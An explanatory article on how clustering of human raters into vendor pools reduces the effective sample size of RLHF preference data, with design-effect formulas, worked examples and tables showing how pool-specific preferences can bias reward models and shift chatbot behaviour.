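# Clustered rater pools and the effective sample size of human feedback data

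## What human feedback data is and why its raters are not independent

Human feedback data records people's judgements of text written by AI models. AI companies pay for these judgements and use them to train and test chatbots. The usual form is a preference label, which records which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Raters, called annotators or labellers in many papers, are people whom a company pays or recruits to judge model outputs or other content. Training a model on such judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

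People usually describe a human feedback dataset by its number of labels, but that number measures the amount of evidence only if each label adds information that the others don't contain. Labels may not meet this condition when the raters work for the same vendor, read the same guidelines and live in the same region.

### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Next, they collect preference labels and use them to train a second model, called the reward model, to give any answer a score meant to predict what raters would prefer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from becoming too different from its starting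 version.

In production, developers usually keep updating the labels and the reward models, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Some of the labels now come from AI judges, which have their own biases. Companies also train models on problems with checkable answers, which don't depend on anyone's taste. According to Lambert, preference training is left mainly with style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The choice of raters probably matters most there.

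*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected human feedback for its model InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the roughly 33,000 training prompts gave at least about 200,000 comparisons. Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, for reasons of cost.

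A reward model needs some rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two answers to it, and r is the score. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers y to y′, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives an answer a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

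The formula uses the same r for every rater. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this a strong assumption, since preferences may vary between annotators. The usual statistical defence, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe it in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, is that there is one stable probability that y beats y′, each label is a noisy sample of it, and the noise averages away with enough labels. For this to work well, the labels have to centre on the right value, and the raters' errors have to be roughly independent of each other.

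Ouyang and colleagues ran into a small problem of this kind. When they shuffled all the pairs together as if each were separate evidence, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, matching the training pairs too closely and doing worse on new ones. Pairs from one ranking share a rater and reuse the same answers, so they are "very correlated within each labeling task". They solved the problem by treating each ranking as one unit. Raters in one office could be correlated in a similar way, but developers may never notice, because the reward model will predict held-out labels from the same office well.

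### Samples, pools and clusters

Survey statisticians have long dealt with this problem, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. The target population is the people whose judgements the feedback is meant to represent, such as all users of a chatbot. A simple random sample is a sample drawn from that population so that every possible group of the chosen size is equally likely to be selected.

Variance measures how spread out a set of values is, as their average squared distance from the mean. An estimate also has a variance, which measures how much it would vary if someone drew the sample many times. The square root of that variance is the standard error. Suppose 60% of a population prefers the blunter of two answers. A simple random sample of 100 people will estimate that share with a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points. With 400 people, the standard error falls to about 2.4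 points, so halving it takes four times as many people.

Companies hire raters from pools, groups who share a vendor, institution or region, rather than drawing them independently. A pool can differ from the target population without anyone noticing. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated a population in which half the people readily call a tweet offensive and half do not, then trained models on rater pools with too many of the tolerant half. The models' accuracy barely changed, but their calibration got worse, meaning that the predicted probabilities no longer matched the share of people who would take offence.

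A cluster is a group that enters the sample as a whole while other groups of its kind are left out, such as one vendor's office chosen from fifty that could have done the work. A stratum is a group in a design that recruits from every group of its kind. If a chatbot serves five countries and the company hires raters in all five, the countries are strata.

The precision lost to clustering depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. It also measures how alike two members of the same group are. It ranges from 0, where two raters from one office resemble each other no more than two raters from different offices, to 1, where everyone in an office answers alike. The design effect measures the lost precision as the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size.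 Dividing the actual number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision.

Suppose ten raters, five in each of two offices, say whether they prefer a terse answer or a chatty one. If the five people in an office always agree, the other four add nothing to the first one's answer, so the ten raters give only two independent opinions. Here ρ is 1, the design effect is 5 and the effective sample size is 2. Hiring ninety more people in the same two offices would leave the effective sample size at 2.

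That calculation treats the two offices as a sample from many. If we cared only about the staff of those two offices, the offices would be strata, and the ten raters would give an exact answer. Whether a group is a cluster therefore depends on whom the data should represent. Raters in real pools will also fall well short of perfect agreement, but in a large pool even a small ρ can substantially reduce the effective sample size.

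### Why raters in one pool may judge alike

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as a measurement and splits its error into parts. Some error comes from the item, which may be ambiguous. Some comes from lasting tendencies of the rater, such as expertise or strong prior opinions, which produce the between-rater variance. The rest is situational, such as error caused by tiredness or a noisy room. The model attributes both lasting tendencies and situational effects to individuals, but raters in one pool can share either. This can happen in four fairly obvious ways.

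Raters may share a culture and a demographic profile. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) analysed eight datasets of safety ratings. Knowing a rater's cultural zone, a grouping of countries by the values their people report in surveys, improved the prediction of ratings in six of the eight. On average, the zone accounted for only about 5% of the variance between raters, and age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for about as much. The effect looks real but modest, at least for safety ratings. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with a modest effect. Its survey of 15,000 people in five countries found that people within each country differed substantially in the values they preferred in a chatbot's answers.

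Raters may have passed the same hiring filter. OpenAI chose the InstructGPT contractors partly for their agreement with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff at 75%. *MENLO* (2025), a project on the quality of model answers in 47 languages, required 80% accuracy on practice tests that the researchers had labelled beforehand. The one relevant comparison does not show that such screening makes raters more alike, although choosing people who agree with the same researchers ought to. OpenAI also hired a group from the same vendors without the screening test, and its members agreed with each other 77% of the time, against 73% for the screened group. Screening may still narrow the range of opinion in ways that a raw agreement rate misses, but this comparison gives no evidence of that.

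Shared instructions and training are a more likely source of similarity among raters, because they are meant to make raters judge alike. Raters for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, went through a compulsory calibration phase with group debriefings to align their reading of the guidelines. Agreement rose over similar sessions in *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), where two annotators sorted statements from emotional-support conversations into nine categories and met after each round to discuss their disagreements. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, went from 0.50 in the first round to 0.67 in the fourth, with a dip in between. This result comes from two people on one task, and the team was revising the category definitions at the same time, so some of the gain may come from clearer wording.

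Working conditions are the last and least certain of the four. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that raters at one vendor often share schedules, tools, policies and exposure to distressing material, and hypothesize that strain could push all of them towards, say, answers that offer immediate emotional reassurance. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and little of it concerns people who rank chatbot answers.

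### Likeness that is wanted and likeness that misleads

Plenty of agreement is harmless. If raters everywhere mark down an answer that puts Venus farther from the Sun than the Earth, they agree because the answer is wrong. Agreement of that sort does not raise ρ, since ρ only registers differences between pools and here the pools do not differ. It follows that a high agreement rate says very little about clustering. Five colleagues may agree because the question is easy or because they are colleagues, and the way to find out is to ask people in another pool. (A pool can also be unanimous and mistaken. Raters without medical training might well all reject a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures.)

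Agreement is also welcome when a company pays raters to apply its policy. If the rule is to reject any answer that denigrates a protected group, raters who apply it identically are doing the job properly, because the goal isn't to estimate public taste. For their preference dataset, however, Zhang and colleagues told raters to give their own opinions rather than apply an outside rubric. Under that instruction, a habit that raters had picked up from shared training would contaminate the data.

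Most real tasks mix policy with taste. InstructGPT's raters had to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, but in borderline cases they had to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Policy can also have unintended effects. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the finished model hedged so much partly because they had instructed raters to reward epistemic humility. When asked about a cannonball fired at a pumpkin, it listed the many factors involved, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. More raters with the same instruction would have produced the same bias toward hedging.

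A pool-specific preference is a difference between pools in how much a feature of an answer, such as length or bluntness, counts in its favour. When the labels are meant to represent a broad population, such a preference makes the estimate less precise than the number of labels suggests. It also biases the estimate if the pools a company hired differ on average from the population, and collecting more labels from the same pools does not remove that bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk separate these effects in their model, where correlation between raters lowers precision but does not change the average shift. The effects are hard to separate in a dataset with two or three pools, because a preference specific to those pools looks the same as one shared by the population.

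Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their reward models had merely learned the quirks of particular raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on the groups in training. The small drop is reassuring about individual quirks, but all five groups came through the same vendors, so the test could not detect a taste shared by the whole pool.

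InstructGPT's training data can therefore plausibly be counted as at least 200,000 comparisons, about 40 people, or two vendors. Which count is closest to the effective sample size depends on ρ, which nobody has directly measured among RLHF raters, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk.

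## How clustering reduces the effective sample size

Averaging ratings within a pool partly cancels the raters' independent errors, but not a bias that the whole pool shares. We can work out the resulting loss of precision with a short calculation.

### The variance of a sum

Suppose a company asks n raters whether they approve of an answer and records each reply as a label, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The raters come from K pools of m raters each, so n = Km. Each label has variance σ², where σ is the standard deviation, not the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is ρσ² for two labels from the same pool and zero for two labels from different pools.

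The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. One pool contains m labels and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so:

Var(sum of one pool) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The K pools are independent, so their variances add. Dividing the grand total by n to get a mean divides its variance by n²:

Var(mean) = (σ²/n)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

A simple random sample of n people would give σ²/n, so the bracket is the design effect, which survey statisticians name after Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. Economists call it the Moulton factor. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain that even a tiny ρ can matter because the number of pairs grows with the square of the pool's size. A pool of 10 raters has 90 ordered pairs, and a pool of 1,000 has 999,000.

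Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through an example with 1,000 raters in pools of 200 and ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the effective sample size is 1,000 / 20.9, or about 48 raters. If 60% of people approve, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a simple random sample of 1,000.

Even ρ = 0.1 implies large differences between pools. For a yes-or-no question, ρσ² is the variance of the pools' true approval rates. With 60% approval overall, σ² is 0.24, so ρ = 0.1 implies a standard deviation between pools of √0.024, or about 15 points. Typical pools would have approval rates between 45% and 75%, so 0.1 may be too high for many questions. With ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is a more ordinary 5 points or so, and the design effect for pools of 200 is still about 3. ρ also depends on the question, since two offices might agree about whether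 code runs and disagree about whether a joke is funny.

Real pools also differ in size. If pool j has m_j raters, the same counting of pairs gives:

Design effect = 1 + (Σm_j² / Σm_j − 1)ρ

So Σm²/Σm replaces m. This ratio is the average size of the pool that a randomly chosen rater belongs to, and large pools raise it. Suppose one vendor supplies 600 of the 1,000 raters and four others supply 100 each. The average pool still has 200 raters, but Σm²/Σm is 400. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 40.9 and the effective sample size is about 24, half of what equal pools would give. The plain average size is a poor substitute for Σm²/Σm when pools are this uneven, although Anglin (2026), who applies Kish's formula to tests of text classifiers in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, repeats Kish's advice that it is a reasonable approximation.

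### The ceiling

For K equal pools, the effective sample size is therefore:

n_eff = Km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

As m grows, the numerator and denominator both grow linearly, and the ratio approaches K/ρ without reaching it (unless ρ is 1). Five pools with ρ = 0.05 can therefore never be worth more than 100 independent raters, however many raters each pool has. With 19 raters per pool, the 95 raters are worth 50 independent ones, and adding more raters to these pools can contribute at most the equivalent of another 50.

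The table gives the effective sample size for different numbers of raters and pools, assuming pools of equal size, one label per rater and ρ = 0.05.

| Raters in total | 5 pools | 20 pools | 50 pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 83 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 290 | 513 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 385 | 913 |
| 100,000 | 99.9 | 398 | 991 |
| No limit | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |

A thousand raters in 50 pools are worth five times as much as a hundred thousand raters in 5.

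Medical researchers run into this ceiling in trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, give a quick check for it. If a trial would need n independent people in each arm, it needs more than nρ clusters in each arm, however many people each cluster can supply. Their example is a trial of support workers for breastfeeding mothers in a region with 40 midwifery teams, 20 for each arm. Detecting a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50% would take 385 independent women per arm. Similar trials had reported values of ρ throughout the range from 0.005 to 0.07. If ρ is 0.005, two teams per arm pass the check, and with all 20 the trial needs only 22 women from each team. If ρ is 0.07, the trial would need 27 teams per arm, so 20 are too few however many women each team recruits.

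A trial with just over the minimum number of clusters needs very large clusters. *A multicomponent family support intervention in intensive care units* calculated a minimum of five clusters per arm, with unlimited recruitment in each. Planning for eight reduced the requirement to 47 people per cluster.

The same check works for raters. A company that wants the precision of 400 independent people, with ρ = 0.05, needs more than 20 pools. It also needs a decent estimate of ρ, and a bad estimate does the most harm when there are few pools. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* considers trials planned with ρ = 0.005 when the true value is 0.01. The chance of detecting the effect drops from the intended 80% to 77.7% with 20 clusters per arm, and to 70.8% with five.

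The effective sample size of a single cluster cannot exceed 1/ρ, and AI judges are an extreme example of this limit. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven language models whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged each item ten times, with some randomness in its output so that the verdicts could differ. A model's ten verdicts on one item form a cluster. Zhang and Martinez calculated ρ separately for correct and incorrect answers so that agreement about the truth would not inflate it.

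On a set of items with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ρ was still between 0.50 and 0.93, and ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The least correlated model under the standard prompt had a ρ of 0.503. By the formula, ten more verdicts would raise its effective number of verdicts from 1.81 to 1.89, and infinitely many would raise it to 1.99. Across all settings, treating ten verdicts as independent made the standard error too small by a median factor of about 2.7. People in one office surely resemble each other far less than repeated runs of one program do, so these values can't be used to estimate ρ among human raters, but the same formula applies.

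### Pools, raters and labels

So far each rater has given one label. Real raters give many, and one person's labels resemble each other for reasons that may have nothing to do with the pool. To separate the two, write each label as an overall mean plus a pool effect, a rater effect and a residual, all independent of each other. This adds one level to the random-effects model that MacKinnon and colleagues use to illustrate clustering. If K pools, R raters and n labels are spread evenly, the mean of the labels contains an average of K pool effects, an average of R rater effects and an average of n residuals, so:

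Var(mean) = σ²pool/K + σ²rater/R + σ²residual/n

R is the total number of raters across all pools. When each rater gives one label, R equals n and the formula reduces to Kish's, where ρ is σ²pool divided by the total variance.

More labels from the same raters reduce only the last term. New raters from the same pools who each add labels reduce both the middle and last terms. Only new pools reduce the first term.

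A made-up dataset has 100,000 labels from 500 raters in 5 pools, on a question where 60% approve. Differences between pools account for 5% of the variance, differences between raters within a pool for 20%, and the residual for 75%. The next table compares three ways of expanding or rearranging the labeling work.

| Change | Pools | Raters | Labels | Standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
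|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 500 | 100,000 | 5.0 | 96 |
| Twice the labels | 5 | 500 | 200,000 | 5.0 | 96 |
| Twice the raters | 5 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 4.9 | 98 |
| Twice the pools | 10 | 500 | 100,000 | 3.6 | 185 |

Because 96% of the variance of the mean comes from the pool term, doubling the number of labels barely increases the effective sample size. Spreading the same number of labels across twice as many pools nearly doubles it, though each new vendor requires contracts, training and quality checks.

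These shares are assumptions, and different shares can reverse the advice. If pools hardly differ and individuals differ a lot, recruiting new raters is the better choice. The formula also leaves out the prompts. When many raters judge the same prompts, the ratings are grouped by prompt as well as by pool, and the calculation needs another term for that grouping.

### Precision and bias

A small standard error is no sign that an estimate is close to the truth.

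Suppose 70% of one half of the target population approves of an answer, and 40% of the other half does, so the true approval rate is 55%. If a vendor recruits 90% of its raters from the first half, its expected approval rate is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%. With 10,000 labels, one from each of 10,000 raters, the standard error is about half a point, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 66% to 68%, at least 11 points above the true rate. Collecting ten times as many labels would reduce the standard error to 0.15 points but would not reduce the 12-point error.

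Mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is one way to measure the damage. Here it is 0.12² + 0.0047², or about 0.0144, nearly all of it from bias. By this measure, the 10,000 labels are about as accurate as a simple random sample of n = 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.0144, or about 17 people.

The size of ρ does not affect such a bias. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, strain shifts 20% of the labels by 15 points. This moves the overall rate by 3 points whether ρ is 0, 0.1 or 0.2, even though the effective size of the workforce is 1,000, 48 and 25 respectively.

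The same error can nonetheless count as bias if we take the vendor as given, or as between-pool variance if we treat the vendor as one of many the company might have hired. Suppose the vendor in the 67% example came from a large market where half the vendors recruit 90% of their raters from the first group and the other half recruit 90% from the second. Vendors of the second kind would have an approval rate of 43%, and the average over vendors would be 55%. A company that picked a vendor at random would therefore have no bias, but its estimate would always be 12 points off. The variance between vendors is 0.12² = 0.0144, so ρ = 0.0144 / 0.2475 = 0.058, and the ceiling for one vendor is 1 / 0.058, or about 17, as before.

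### Vendors are not a random sample

Kish's formula assumes that the pools are drawn at random from a large number of pools, but companies do not choose vendors at random.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that researchers cannot tell from the data alone whether to adjust for clustering, because the answer depends on how they drew the sample and assigned any treatment. Sampling is a reason to adjust when the population contains clusters that the sample left out, and the usual adjustment assumes that the sample includes only a small fraction of the clusters. Abadie and colleagues simulated 10 million people in 100 equal clusters. A treatment, assigned at random to individuals, raised the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the rest. They then sampled 1% of the people completely at random. The sample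 included people from every cluster, so the clusters were really strata. In one such sample, the clustered standard error was 0.100 and the ordinary one was 0.004. Over 10,000 repetitions, the ordinary one proved accurate.

Most rater pools probably fall between these cases. If a company hired 5 of only 10 comparable vendors, then under standard survey theory the pool term would be multiplied by 1 − 5/10, which halves it. A harder problem is that companies presumably choose vendors by price, capacity and languages. Vendors chosen on the same criteria may recruit similar people, and then the differences among the hired vendors will understate how much they all differ from the target population. The error could also be smaller than the formula implies, for instance if a company deliberately hired vendors with contrasting workforces.

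The formula still estimates how far the result would typically move if the company had hired other vendors of the same kind, which a careful buyer would want to know. MacKinnon and colleagues work in a tradition that requires no literal random draw and treats each sample as one outcome of a process that could have turned out differently. The disagreement matters less for planning than it seems, because hiring more people from a vendor does not remove its pool's lean, whether that lean is a random draw or a fixed fact about the vendor.

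### Why the loss stays hidden

Measuring clustering requires estimating the variance between pools, and the sample size for that estimate is the number of pools. Five pools provide five averages, and estimating their common mean uses one of the five degrees of freedom, leaving four. Three pools leave two, and a single pool leaves none, so an analyst can't detect that pool's shared bias from its own data.

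With only three to five pools, there are two to four degrees of freedom for estimating how much approval rates vary between pools, so the estimate is imprecise. Suppose the pools are large, their true approval rates follow a normal distribution, and the estimated standard deviation between them is 5 percentage points. With five pools, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 3 to 14 points. With three pools, it runs from under 3 to about 31, so the data can't show whether the pools differ slightly or greatly.

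Instead of estimating ρ, economists often use clustered standard errors, which they calculate from the variation between clusters. This method allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster, but it needs many clusters. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warned that with 5 to 30 clusters, standard tests can detect nonexistent effects too often. In their simulations, tests meant to have a 5% false alarm rate could have a 10% rate. Their method, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the test statistic varies, brought the rate back to 5%.

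No number of clusters is always safe. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, the usual method can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones. For example, in simulations where one of 201 clusters contained half the sample, the false alarm rate of a 5% test approached 50%. A preference dataset with one dominant vendor would have the same problem and far fewer clusters.

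A jackknife, which leaves out each cluster in turn and measures how far the estimate moves, tends to be more reliable than the usual method, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) compares several corrections on data from school classes, and the standard errors for the main effect differ substantially between methods. MacKinnon (2025) said in a talk titled *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* that we cannot know when the number of clusters is large enough, because several other features of the data can matter greatly.

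Anglin shrinks the effective sample size a second time to reflect the uncertainty in the variance estimate itself. This adjustment multiplies the sample size by (1.96/t)², where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval and t is the larger multiplier that applies for K pools, with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For five pools, t is 2.78, so the factor is about one half, and the 48 effective raters in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example become 24. For three pools, the factor is about one fifth. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, 95% intervals contained the true value 93.0% of the time with only the first adjustment and 94.7% of the time with both.

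In practice an analyst may not cluster by pool, because the rater looks like the natural unit. In the made-up dataset of 100,000 labels from 500 raters in 5 pools, the true standard error is 5.0 points. An analyst who treats all labels as independent gets about 0.15 points, and one who clusters by rater gets about 1.1 and may reasonably feel cautious. MacKinnon and colleagues note that clustering at too fine a level generally produces serious over-rejection, which gets worse as the sample grows with the number of clusters fixed.

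Repeating the measurement with the same 500 raters would not expose the mistake either. A second batch of 100,000 labels would typically differ from the first by only about 0.2 points, so it would seem to confirm the first result.

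## When clustered raters distort a reward model

Kish's formula gives the precision of a mean, such as the share of people who approve of an answer. A reward model instead estimates how much each feature of an answer, such as its length or bluntness, matters to raters. Some differences between rater pools don't affect those estimates, but others do, and later training can magnify their effects.

### Leniency cancels in a comparison

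Suppose rater i in pool j values an answer y at

u(y) = a_i + w_j z(y)

Here a_i is the rater's general leniency, z(y) is the amount of some feature in the answer, and w_j is the weight the pool gives that feature. A real reward model uses many unlabeled features, but one is enough for the algebra.

If the rater grades answers one at a time, a_i goes straight into the grades, and an office full of generous people will have a high average. In a comparison, the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two values:

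u(y) − u(y′) = (a_i − a_i) + w_j[z(y) − z(y′)] = w_j[z(y) − z(y′)]

The leniency cancels out, whether it belonged to one person or to the whole office, and so does anything else that raises or lowers both answers' scores equally, such as a dislike of the topic. The weight w_j remains, and differences in w_j between pools are the pool-specific preferences.

A constant can drop out later in training for the same reason. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a reward model that scored identical answers about 0.24 higher when the prompt's demographic attribute was white or male. That constant has no effect under GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward model also gave a bonus to answers written for the particular version of the prompt. This bonus differs from answer to answer, so it does affect training.

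Differences in how raters use the scoring scale cancel out only if the same person judges both answers in a pair. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries scored several chatbots' answers. They formed pairs only from scores that the same rater gave at the same point in a conversation, so it didn't matter if one person's 60 was another person's 80.

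The subtraction doesn't remove two other habits. Some raters tend to pick whichever answer comes first, which developers can handle by shuffling the order. Others click carelessly, which adds noise that pulls the fitted weights towards zero, so a pool with many careless raters will seem to give every feature less weight than it really does.

### A floor that more labels cannot lower

Write the weight in pool j as w + d_j, where w is the average over all the pools a company might have hired and the deviations d_j have standard deviation τ. Suppose the company hires K pools at random and collects so many labels that it knows each pool's weight exactly. Its estimate of w is the average of K weights, and that average still has variance τ²/K. With a finite number of labels n, spread evenly, ordinary sampling error comes on top:

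Standard error = √(τ²/K + v/n), which is never below τ/√K

Here v is the variance a single label would give. In a logistic regression, v is about 4 if we measure the feature difference in standard deviations and the answers are closely matched. The table shows the result for τ = 0.2 and four pools.

| Labels | Standard error if labels were independent | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.118 |
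| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.102 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

The standard error stays at 0.1 however many labels the company buys. About 400 independent comparisons would give the same standard error. A weight of 0.2 means that an answer with one standard deviation more of the feature wins 55% of the time instead of 50%. A developer who estimated a weight of 0.15 from these four pools could not be confident that the wider population likes the feature at all.

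The floor is different for each feature. Pools presumably agree that working code beats broken code, so τ should be small for that feature and larger for matters of style. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) estimated such spreads between individual raters rather than between pools. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text representations into a small set of readable features, to find how paired answers differ. Then they estimated how much each feature's weight varied between raters in the preference dataset collected by Zhang and colleagues.

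Raters differed most on the choice between prose and bulleted lists. The weight for prose averaged −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between raters, and the model implied that 18% of raters preferred prose. The next most divisive feature had a standard deviation of 0.22, and the least divisive had 0.07.

These figures measure variation between individual raters, whereas τ measures variation between pools. If people were assigned to pools at random, their tastes would mostly average out, and the weight for prose would vary between pools of 200 by only about 0.42/√200 = 0.03. In practice, τ depends on how much of the variance between raters lies between pools. In the safety ratings that Saakyan and colleagues analysed, cultural zones accounted for about 5% of the variance between raters. If that share held here, which is a guess, τ for prose would be 0.42 × √0.05, or about 0.09, and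 the floor with four pools would be just under 0.05. Even for prose, the most divisive feature, a τ of 0.2 would require pools to account for 23% of the variance. So 0.2 is probably too high for most features and ordinary vendors.

Groups recruited in very different ways can differ much more. Movva and colleagues found that raters favored flippant jokes on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, but disfavored them in HH-RLHF, a dataset of paid annotators' choices. The prompts and settings also differed, so taste may not fully explain the result.

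### Task routing and Moulton's factor

Clustering can spoil the estimate of a weight even if every pool has the same weight. In that case it matters who judges which prompts. The general form of the Moulton factor, for a coefficient in a regression, is:

Design effect ≈ 1 + (m − 1)ρxρe

Here m is the number of comparisons per pool, and ρx measures how alike the feature values are within a pool. ρe does the same for the errors, which are whatever the regression's features leave unexplained. Kish's formula is the case ρx = 1, because a mean is the coefficient on a constant, and a constant doesn't vary within a pool.

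*A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) repeats an example of Moulton's with 18,946 earners in 49 US states. The within-state correlation of the errors was only 0.032. For a variable that takes a single value in each state, the within-state correlation ρx is 1. With an average of 387 people per state, the default variance must then be multiplied by 13.3, which makes the correct standard error 3.7 times the default one.

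Suppose a company compares a new model's answers with an old model's to estimate how much raters value length. It sends all Spanish prompts to one office. On those prompts, the new answers are much longer, and the office prefers them for their better grammar, which the company didn't measure. The fitted weight on length will be too high because the routing links a shared difference in length to a shared error, the office's unmeasured preference for better grammar.

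Suppose ρx = 0.5 and ρe = 0.05, values assumed here to show the size of the effect. With m = 200 comparisons per pool, the factor is 1 + 199 × 0.025, or about 6, so the true standard error is about 2.4 times the default. With 2,000 comparisons per pool, the factor is about 51. If the company instead spread prompts at random over its offices, each office would judge a similar mix, so ρx would be close to zero and the factor close to 1. Some routing is unavoidable because raters have to be able to read the prompt's language.

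Random assignment does not remove pool-specific preferences, though. Moulton's factor assumes that everyone has the same weight. If pool j's weight is instead w + d_j, the error on each of its comparisons contains d_j z, where z is now the feature difference between the two answers. In a linear regression, an error affects the estimated weight through its product with z, which here is d_j z². Since z² is never negative, the contributions from one pool never differ in sign, even if the company assigned the prompts at random. Across pools, these contributions produce the floor of τ/√K.

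Abadie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about fixed effects, which give each cluster its own intercept in a regression. Including them removes the need to adjust for clustering if the effect under study is the same in every cluster. A pairwise comparison removes leniency much as a fixed effect removes a cluster's average, so it also removes the need to adjust only if pools weigh features alike.

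Random assignment makes differences between rater groups easier to find. If two offices judge the same kinds of pairs and their fitted weights differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the raters or their instructions. If one office judges only Spanish pairs and the other only English, the difference could just as well come from the prompts.

### From a shared shift to a changed chatbot

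Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace what happens when raters share a bias. Take two answers that raters would choose equally often, and suppose that some shared condition moves the more reassuring one from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference is the logarithm of the odds, so a reward model that fits this pair exactly will change its reward difference by:

Δr = ln(0.53/0.47) − ln(0.50/0.50) ≈ 0.12

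Let λ be the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting version. Ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The shift therefore multiplies the odds of the favoured answer over the other by exp(0.12/λ).

The size of this effect depends heavily on λ. Suppose the two answers are the only options and the chatbot would otherwise give each half the time. With λ = 1, the odds of the reassuring answer rise by a factor of 1.13, and the chatbot gives it 53% of the time, the same rate at which the raters chose it. With λ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3 and the chatbot gives it 77% of the time. With λ = 0.05, the share is 92%. The middle case is plausible, since Sana and colleagues used 0.1 for the equivalent setting in their experiments.

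The same arithmetic applies to the floor on the standard error. If a feature's weight is off by 0.1, the reward difference between two answers that differ by one standard deviation in that feature is also off by 0.1. With λ = 0.1, this multiplies their odds by about 2.7. Hiring these four pools rather than another four typically produces an error of this size, even if no rater is tired or mistaken.

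These shifts are calculated, and their size in actual RLHF systems is unknown. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call their values illustrative. The calculation assumes that the reward model fits the pair exactly and that training reaches the optimum. Real training usually stops before the optimum, which would weaken the effect.

Imperfect fitting could also strengthen the distortion. A pair of responses that splits raters evenly should get a reward difference near zero. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models instead predicted similar differences for pairs that divided raters and pairs on which they agreed, even when trained on every rater's label.

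### Models trained on different groups of raters

The available experiments group raters by country, politics, ethnicity or gender, or simply by the website they use, and none of them compares vendors.

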